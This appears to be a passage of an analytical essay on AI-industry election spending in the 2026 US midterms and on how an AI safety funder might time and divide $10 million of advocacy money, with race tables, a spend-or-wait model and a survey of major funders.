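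A candidate with a 20% chance usually loses, so Bores's defeat does not show that the advice was bad. Lasher's views are a better reason to doubt it, because the value of electing Bores depended on how much he differed from whoever would win otherwise, and on AI he and Lasher turned out to differ little. Supporters also hoped that a win would encourage other legislators to stand up to the industry. A narrow loss can't do that as clearly, though Bot Mutiny quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

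### South Carolina and the data center votes

The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina's Senate race. Darline Graham, a Republican, took her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July 2026. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers, spent $4.8 million backing her, some of it in a primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a late October poll that had them tied at 48%. Andrews won 51.1% to 46.7%.

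Andrews used the money as an argument against Graham. Graham had said in an August debate that the country needed data centers, at a time when seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area. An advertisement by a group supporting Democrats claimed that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign". That attack would have been harder to make without the $4.8 million.

Stan reports that on the same day, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. This is strong evidence that voters oppose the buildings, but weaker evidence that they support rules on the models that run inside them. Someone may vote against a data center because of electricity bills or noise and have no opinion on safety tests. The measures do show that the industry can lose badly when it needs voters' direct consent, much as tobacco companies lost three of their five tax fights in California.

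### Why Brockman stopped giving

The super PAC Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half of it in 2026, but the second $25 million never came. In June, Greg Brockman told OpenAI employees in a Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). He wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted them. Some employees had criticized his first gift as an attempt to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, an opposing super PAC. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) attributes his decision to pressure from staff.

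Brockman could presumably have afforded the gift, but it drew objections from people whose skills OpenAI needs, a problem that tobacco companies rarely faced. An advocate who persuades AI researchers to object may therefore reduce the industry's spending without raising any money to match it.

In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Altman is not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had been trying to distance itself from the super PAC since June. He also spoke a month before the general election. Still, OpenAI's president had helped finance the effort, so Altman had little to gain from calling it a failure if he thought it was succeeding.

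### Dollars per race and dollars per win

Dividing $79 million by 68 seats gives an average of $1.16 million per seat. If the total includes all $27.4 million of AI money in Bores's race, the average for the other 67 seats is $0.77 million. Neither average is typical of a race, because much of the money went to a few contests.

Dollars per win is even less useful to a funder, who needs to know how much the spending changed each candidate's chance of winning. Suppose a super PAC spends $100,000 on each of 50 candidates in safe seats and $10 million on one candidate in a close race, who loses. It can report 50 wins out of 51 at $300,000 a win, although it may not have changed any result. If each safe candidate already had a 98% chance of winning, $100,000 could add at most two points, so each point cost at least $50,000 and possibly far more.

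Competitive races are more informative, but few of them had much AI money. The table shows six, using figures from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026).

| Race | Groups wanting lighter rules | Groups wanting stricter rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Andrews (D) |
| Florida 25th District | $0.26 million for Moskowitz (D) | $0.86 million for Singer (R) | Moskowitz (D) |
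| Montana 1st District | $0.59 million for Flint (R) | – | Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1st District | $0.51 million for Buckhout (R), in her primary | $0.61 million against Buckhout | Davis (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $1.58 million for Rutinel (D) or against his opponent | Rutinel (D) |
| Nebraska Senate | – | $0.27 million for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts (R) |

Groups wanting lighter rules backed the winner in one race out of four, and groups wanting stricter rules did so in three out of four. If each race were a coin flip, a side would win one or none of four races 31% of the time, so this record proves very little.

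Party explains the results better than AI money. A Democrat won each of the five races that had a Democratic candidate, including the one in Florida, where Leading the Future supported the Democrat and Public First spent three times as much on the Republican. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. Pro-industry groups had put $18.5 million into Republicans and $11 million into Democrats by late October, according to Rouhandeh, so a good year for Democrats was bound to make their spending look ineffective.

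### Competing explanations

One reading is that public attention mattered more than money. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety group Encode told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him. Industry spending also seems to have helped the other side raise money. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers attributed to a backlash against the spending on Bores's race and others like it.

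Kansas is a reason to be cautious about this explanation. It is also strongly Republican and also elected a Democratic senator, although AI groups spent only $81,000 there, so Andrews might have won without the nickname. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore did not oppose a large data center project, yet he survived a primary challenge from a state legislator who had made it a central issue. Rogelberg reports that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance when Blue Rose Research surveyed more than 6,000 people in 2026. AI had risen faster than any other issue, but most voters were still choosing candidates for other reasons.

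The money may also have worked in ways that election results do not show. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. The attacks on Bores may have frightened other legislators, as the crypto super PAC Fairshake probably did in 2024, but nobody will record a decision not to sponsor an AI bill. Sledge suggested to The Intercept that money for safe seats may be meant to buy a few allies in Congress who can stop regulation. Because of the status quo advantage, a few allies on the relevant committee could be more useful than a senator from South Carolina.

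Legislators could also have drawn the opposite lesson. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, attacked AI super PACs during his campaign and won a state senate primary. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Legislators may also have noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. When reporters asked about it, a founder of the network talked about supporting a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails."

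Leading the Future's results may also reflect beginner's mistakes. The group was little more than a year old on election day, and it could avoid some of these mistakes next time by choosing less prominent targets and keeping AI out of its advertisements. It has $20 million left and donors who can give much more. But experience does not guarantee better results, since Fairshake, the group it was modeled on, did worse in its second election than in its first.

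So far, the elections fit the low estimates of pass-through on prominent questions somewhat better than the high ones. If industry money strongly raised the price advocates pay for influence whenever it appeared, Leading the Future's spending should have achieved more than the defeat of one candidate whose replacement shares his views. This is weak evidence, because a national swing towards Democrats could have hidden an effect of a few percentage points.

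### What votes in the new Congress would show

A vote on preemption would be the best test, since overriding state laws is Leading the Future's main goal. The network chose people who already agreed with it, so the test should compare the members it supported with unsupported members of the same party, from similar districts, who held similar positions before the network started in August 2025. If the supported members are much more likely to vote for preemption without strong federal rules, the money probably mattered.

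Finding those earlier positions will take some work. The Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against freezing state AI laws was too lopsided to distinguish senators from one another. *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from 1 (skeptical of AI) to 5 (enthusiastic), as Rouhandeh describes, but only in September 2026, after most of the primary money had arrived. Members' older statements and the bills they sponsored would be a better starting point.

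If members fear Leading the Future, that should affect who is willing to sponsor a bill before it affects any vote. The group spent most of its money in primaries, so members in safe seats, who can lose only in a primary, have the most reason to worry. If they become less willing to sponsor AI safety bills than members in competitive seats with similar views, the attack on Bores may have deterred them despite Lasher's victory.

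Committee work may be better evidence of the industry's influence than final votes. A member who owes the industry a favor can help weaken a popular safety bill's definition of an independent auditor in committee, then vote for the bill on the House floor. If the members whom Leading the Future supported vote like their colleagues on the bill but differently on such details, its money will have bought influence over provisions that few voters follow.

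## Deciding when and where to fund

The new Congress will take months to reach such votes, and a funder with $10 million has to decide before then whether to spend it. Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the return on the money exceeds the growth in the price of influence plus the chance that others settle the question during that year.

### What a year's wait costs

If the return is *r*, the growth in the price is *g* and the chance of settlement is *h*, a dollar kept for a year buys (1 + *r*)(1 − *h*)/(1 + *g*) times as much influence as a dollar spent today. When these rates are small, waiting buys more influence only if *r* is larger than about *g* + *h*.

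Suppose the $10 million earns 7% over a year and grows to $10.7 million. By POGO's count, lobbying spending by Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia rose by 61% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Suppose the funder expects it to rise by 61% again. The table shows what the money would buy after a year, at today's prices.

| Change in the price of influence | No chance of settlement | 10% chance | 25% chance |
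|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 61% (full pass-through) | $6.6 million | $6.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Rises 12% (20% pass-through) | $9.5 million | $8.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Rises 6% (10% pass-through) | $10.1 million | $9.1 million | $7.6 million |
| Falls 20% (public attention helps advocates) | $13.4 million | $12.0 million | $10.0 million |

With no chance of settlement, the break-even pass-through is 11.5%, because 11.5% of 61% is 7%. The middle estimates from the lobbying studies fall on either side of this, at 10% for a prominent bill and 25% for a quiet rule. The difference matters little, since the wait would leave the funder with $10.1 million for the prominent bill and $9.3 million for the quiet rule.

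A 61% rise is also high for the industry as a whole, since Google's and Microsoft's lobbying has barely grown. If total spending rose by 20% and the pass-through were 16%, the price would go up by about 3% and waiting would leave $10.4 million.

The chance that a policy question will be settled before the money is spent matters more. Even if the price of influence stays the same, a 7% chance of settlement within the year cancels that year's investment return. The fight over preemption could easily end in 2027, because both chambers of Congress have drafts. A funder who puts that chance at 25% gains nothing by waiting, even if public attention cuts the price by a fifth. Congress is much less likely to decide next year what an auditor must be allowed to see, so a funder loses less by waiting to work on that question.

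The table treats the money as worthless once the question is settled, which is too pessimistic. If the funder could move it to a policy half as valuable, a 25% chance that the question is settled would reduce the money's expected value by only 12.5%. The 20% fall in price is also an assumption. Public attention could raise the price instead if it turned AI safety into one party's cause.

Small differences compound as the wait gets longer. If industry spending rose by 61% every year and the pass-through were 20%, after three years $10 million would buy as much influence as $8.7 million buys today. A 10% yearly chance of settlement would reduce the $8.7 million to $6.3 million.

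### The case for moving money to advocacy

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, began a series of essays with an appeal for money. He warned that the Center would close unless it found new funding within 30 days. The Center lobbied Congress for mandatory audits of the most advanced AI models and for a government office that could block unsafe ones. It had started in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. In under two years, a staff averaging about six people held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices accepted the Center's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed.

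Later essays in the series made a general case for shifting money from research to advocacy. They estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the main obstacle was the companies' incentives, which researchers already understood well enough. They also stressed how long laws take to change companies' behavior. A bill introduced in May 2025 with overwhelming support might do so by October 2027. If advocates first had to build that support, the change might not come until 2030. A funder who waits three years should therefore expect results in the 2030s.

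In the comments, one reader objected to the series' count of 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon. The reader pointed out that outside lobbyists serve many clients, and that in 2024 several at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The reader thought the teams working specifically on advanced AI were more evenly matched. Green-Lowe replied that the count showed only that somebody would notice a safety bill, and that total spending would be a better measure of influence. The reader had a point, because even total spending covers far more than any one bill.

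The Center closed for lack of money. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, an essay by a former member of its staff, puts part of the blame on the Center itself, which hired too quickly, gave some people jobs that did not suit them and lost two of its founding team early. It also argues that funders set too high a bar for advocacy because they worry that a clumsy campaign could make AI safety partisan. It estimates that direct advocacy received 2.5% of AI safety funding, or $20 million out of $800 million a year, though the share could be from 1% to 15%.

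The Center's closure suggests that waiting has a drawback the decision rule leaves out. An advocacy group can't pause its work while it waits for a donor, and when it closes, most of its contacts in Congress are lost. But California and New York both enacted AI safety laws later that year, so other advocates were able to carry on without the Center.

### An early model of when to spend

The most detailed attempt to calculate the best timing is *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022), published that October, five weeks before ChatGPT. It models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and wants to maximize the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each year the funder divides spending between safety research and influence over how companies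 develop AGI, including through laws, and any unspent money earns a return.

They concluded that the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year, while the field was actually spending at most 3%. If AI safety was moderately difficult, the best rate this decade was about 30% a year if AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and about 12% if it had a 50% chance of arriving by 2040.

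The model assumes that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, equivalent to the price of influence rising about 7.6% a year. That is close to the 10% a year that 61% growth in industry spending would produce if 16% of the growth passed through to the price. But the model also assumes that influence will eventually cost 50 times as much as in 2015. If the price rises by only 6% each time the industry's revenue doubles, revenue would have to double 67 times for the price to rise that much.

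The two prices measure somewhat different things. In the model, influence over one company loses value as rival developers appear, while a law can bind all developers. The inputs are also rough guesses by Cook, who reports thinking about some of them for as little as five minutes.

The model assumed a $4 billion starting fund that grows smoothly, and both assumptions have held up poorly. More than half of the donor wealth behind the starting fund belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within a month. Cook and Corlouer had listed the smooth growth as a limitation, because large new donors might appear suddenly.

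They also cited a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus with a median date of 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that is right, even the model's 2030 scenario is too slow, and the roughly 30% a year it advises spending becomes a minimum. But very short timelines also make some spending useless, because a law that takes five years to pass and implement would come too late.

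Other modelers disagree about the spending rate. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a model in which the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AGI comes soon, though its author says the model is wrong. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found it "super counterintuitive" that the model's spending peaks after AGI's most likely arrival date. Funders cannot set a budget using models that recommend 5% and 30% for similar futures.

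The model's assumption that influence fades supports waiting. It gives influence a half-life of 2.8 years, because the companies that funders can influence may lose ground to other developers. For a vote three years away, only 48% of the influence bought today would remain, while money saved at a 7% annual return would buy 87% as much influence as it would today if the price rose by 12% a year. Relationships with officials may fade about as fast, since officials change jobs. Laws last much longer, so this argument for waiting does not apply to a bill that could pass now.

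### Who pays for AI governance

Nobody publishes a total for AI governance funding alone. The closest substitute is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which tracks giving to all AI safety work, including technical research. The table uses the bulletin's estimates for 2026 and adds Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reports that the coalition has committed $500 million over five years to reduce AI developers' control over the technology.

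| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mainly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | A 26% stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Donors it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | More than a dozen donors, none from major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz |
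| Eight other funders | About $240 million | Various |
| Humanity AI | $100 million (yearly average) | Ten foundations, including MacArthur |

Without Humanity AI, the total is about $1.85 billion, more than three times the $570 million the same funders gave in 2025. Both totals count some money twice, because these funders give to one another. Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally, and the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

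Only part of this money pays for policy work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for research, training and general support. Humanity AI (2026) announced a $10 million call for community-led projects on subjects such as education, jobs and the arts. If direct advocacy still receives 2.5% of AI safety funding, it will get about $46 million in 2026. That is roughly twice what Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia are spending on federal lobbying, but a quarter of the $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the election.

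Safety funding has therefore grown much faster than the three companies' lobbying. In the contest formula, allies' spending raises the price of the next percentage point, and in practice it also raises salaries. A funder who worries only about industry budgets may overlook allies' spending, which is a larger cause of higher prices.

### What Anthropic's share listing may add

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, and much of the resulting wealth is supposed to go to charity. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources.

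Anthropic gave 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, to a Public Benefit Fund. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, these shares will not fund lobbying or political giving in any country. The largest pool of firmly committed money is therefore unavailable for direct advocacy.

At an assumed price of $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, and the company's matching gifts would add about $53 billion. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Even then, much of the money will be held in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that have no deadline for paying out. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* points out that such funds and corporate matching programs often cannot give to 501(c)(4) groups.

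The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company's filing describes these promises as revocable and not legally binding. Most of the founders' shares could stay locked up until late 2027.

The sums are hard to predict because they move with the share price. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth $144 billion on November 23. According to *Fortune*, the shares were about 45% above the offer price by December 4, which would put the same total near $200 billion.

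Donors may also give slowly or choose other causes. The historian Benjamin Soskis says in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) that few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes. But a small share would be enough to change AI policy. If 1% of the employees' pledges and match went to policy over ten years, policy work would receive $76 million a year, almost four times the 2025 estimate for direct advocacy.

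Because of the legal limits, most of that money would probably go to think tanks, universities and training, where salaries would rise first. Donors who can give to a 501(c)(4) without a tax deduction would remain scarce, so their money may become more useful as the charitable money arrives, because a think tank's draft bill does little good if nobody can lobby for it.

### Whether the money can be independent

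The Next Web observes that founders' and employees' shares and corporate budgets all depend on the same few companies. If AI shares crash, safety groups could lose their funding just when companies are cutting their own spending on safety. Donors might also avoid policies that would hurt the companies that made them rich.

Commenters on the closure of the Center for AI Policy argued about this second danger. One found it suspicious that so little money went to pressuring AI companies when leading donors stood to profit from them. The essay's author replied that profit was unlikely to play a role, and that some major funders trust the companies more and think it too early to lobby for rules on them. The first commenter agreed that greed was not the motive, since Moskovitz gives most of his money away, but thought the bias could be subtler, as when newspaper owners hire people who sincerely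 share their outlook. This subtler bias is hard to test for, because a grantmaker could have both good and biased reasons for rejecting the same proposal.

Some funders have tried to separate themselves from the companies. Pollard reports that Moskovitz and Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it invests in AI companies, it will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy funding independent. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

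These steps deal with personal profit better than with dependence on a few donors. Coefficient accounts for more than half of Manifund's total, so a group that loses Coefficient's support has few other funders to turn to. A policy group can protect itself by publishing a list of its donors, limiting the share of its budget that comes from any one company's wealth, and adopting its positions before it asks for money. Refusing all AI money would be simpler, but companies without such scruples could then influence policy unopposed.

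### Holding AI shares to keep up with the industry

Some donors favor the opposite approach, called mission hedging. If AI companies' growth makes influence more expensive, a fund that owns their shares will have more money when it needs more.

The argument justifies only a small holding of AI shares. Suppose the price of influence rises by 6% when the industry doubles in size, and AI shares double too. A $10 million fund with $600,000 in AI shares would gain $600,000, enough to cover the higher price. A larger holding needs a different reason, such as a belief that money will do more good if AI advances quickly. But if AI does advance quickly, the gains might arrive when little time is left to use them.

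AI shares are also too volatile for money that a funder may need at short notice. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $87.64 two trading days later, a fall of 21%. A funder who owns AI shares would also lose money if a strict safety law succeeded, which could invite accusations of a conflict of interest. An index fund that already includes the large technology companies would provide most of the hedge without inviting those accusations.

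### Which purchases will become more expensive

The decision rule gives different answers for different purchases. The price changes in the table are judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Purchase | Likely price over the next two years | When to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | Rises fastest, as new donors compete for few people | Now, with multi-year contracts |
| Outside lobbyists | Rises moderately | When a bill begins to move |
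| Technical drafting | Steady, but the same work achieves less once officials have a text | Before the first draft |
| State campaigns | Rises where companies have already organized | Early in the session, if the law could survive preemption |
| Public campaigns | Could fall as concern grows, but advertising costs more in election years | After a relevant event, or between elections |
| Defense of existing laws | Rises with each serious attempt at repeal | Immediately |
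| Reserve for a crisis | Unpredictable | Within days of the crisis |

The need for experienced staff is the best reason to fund early. *And the need for more AIS advocacy work* reports that most AI safety advocates have at least ten years of experience. It found more than ten fellowships for researchers and none that trained people to go straight into advocacy. Green-Lowe's series suggested paying recruiters about 20% of a new employee's salary and offering long contracts, because people with mortgages will not leave secure jobs for a one-year grant. Training new advocates would lower hiring costs for everyone, but it takes several years.

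Outside lobbyists are easier to hire quickly, since a firm can take on another client. A funder should ask whether the firm also works for an AI company that opposes the bill.

The price of a state campaign does not reflect the risk that federal preemption will cancel the resulting law. If that risk is 30%, the law is worth 30% less to the funder, which is equivalent to paying 43% more for it. This calculation overstates the loss because advocates can also use state laws as something to trade for federal rules.

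Cook and Corlouer's results offer some support for a crisis reserve. In their model, the plan was 36% more successful when a warning shortly before AGI let the funder spend 10% of its money over six months. But that assumes the funder recognizes the warning. The reserve also needs an organization ready to use it, as suggested by the advantage well-staffed groups had in the first weeks of Covid-19.

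### Spending now, waiting or splitting the money

Funders have the strongest reason to spend now where other donors will soon compete for the same thing. Most Anthropic employees will be able to sell or give away their shares from about May 2027, so a group that hires in January 2027 can still offer today's salaries. New York's RAISE Act takes effect that month, and federal preemption could undo it within the year. Forecasts of very powerful AI before 2028 also make work that can succeed quickly more urgent.

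Waiting makes sense when the funder expects to learn something that would change the decision. Suppose a year of research raises the chance that a rule will still be useful in five years from 60% to 66%. Each dollar then buys 10% more expected benefit, which is enough to outweigh the price growth expected for a typical bill. The funder will also learn from the new committees in Congress which members are willing to work on AI. A funder who waits can see where Anthropic's new donors give and fund what they leave out.

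A funder who cannot tell which argument is stronger has good reasons to split the money. Cook and Corlouer assume that doubling a year's spending on influence increases that influence by only 15%. On that assumption, a funder who paid for the whole field would get 74% more influence by spending the same total over two years instead of one. The gain is smaller for a funder who supplies only a little of the field's money, because each year's returns also depend on how much other donors spend.

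Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives another reason. Some work that is useful only if AI develops slowly, such as building a safety community in China, has to start now because it takes a long time. A funder who prepares only for the shortest timelines would miss it.

A funder can also promise money now and pay it later. At a 7% return, $10 million supports three annual payments of $3.56 million, starting immediately, or $10.7 million in all. The group can offer its staff three years of security while most of the money stays invested. But the funder cannot easily leave if the group does badly, so the later payments should depend on a few conditions that both sides agree on in advance.

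The $10 million funder could reasonably spend $4 million over three years on staff and drafting, $2 million on defending existing laws, and $1 million on state or public campaigns, and keep $3 million in reserve. A smaller reserve makes sense for someone who expects transformative AI by 2028, and a larger one for someone who thinks current proposals are badly designed.

### Signs that the plan is going wrong

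Before committing the money, the funder should write down what would change the plan, because it is easy to explain away bad news later.

| Plan | Warning sign | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending now | Salaries for the same jobs rise by more than 15% a year, or posts stay empty for six months | Pay for training instead of bidding for the same people |
| Spending now | Only one party's members will sponsor the bill | Pause public campaigns and look for sponsors in the other party |
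| Waiting | A committee schedules a vote on the question | Spend at once or move the money to another question |
| Waiting | A year passes and the funder has learned nothing that would change the decision | Stop waiting |
| Splitting | An accident of the kind the reserve was for happens, and no money moves within two weeks | Let someone other than the full board release it |
| Any plan | A grantee drops a position that would hurt its donors' companies and cannot explain why | Ask for its reasons in writing and find it other donors |

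A defeat alone is not a reason to stop funding a campaign, because one that raises a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 25% will still fail three times out of four. After each vote, the funder should ask whether the bill got further than similar bills and whether its sponsors want to try again.
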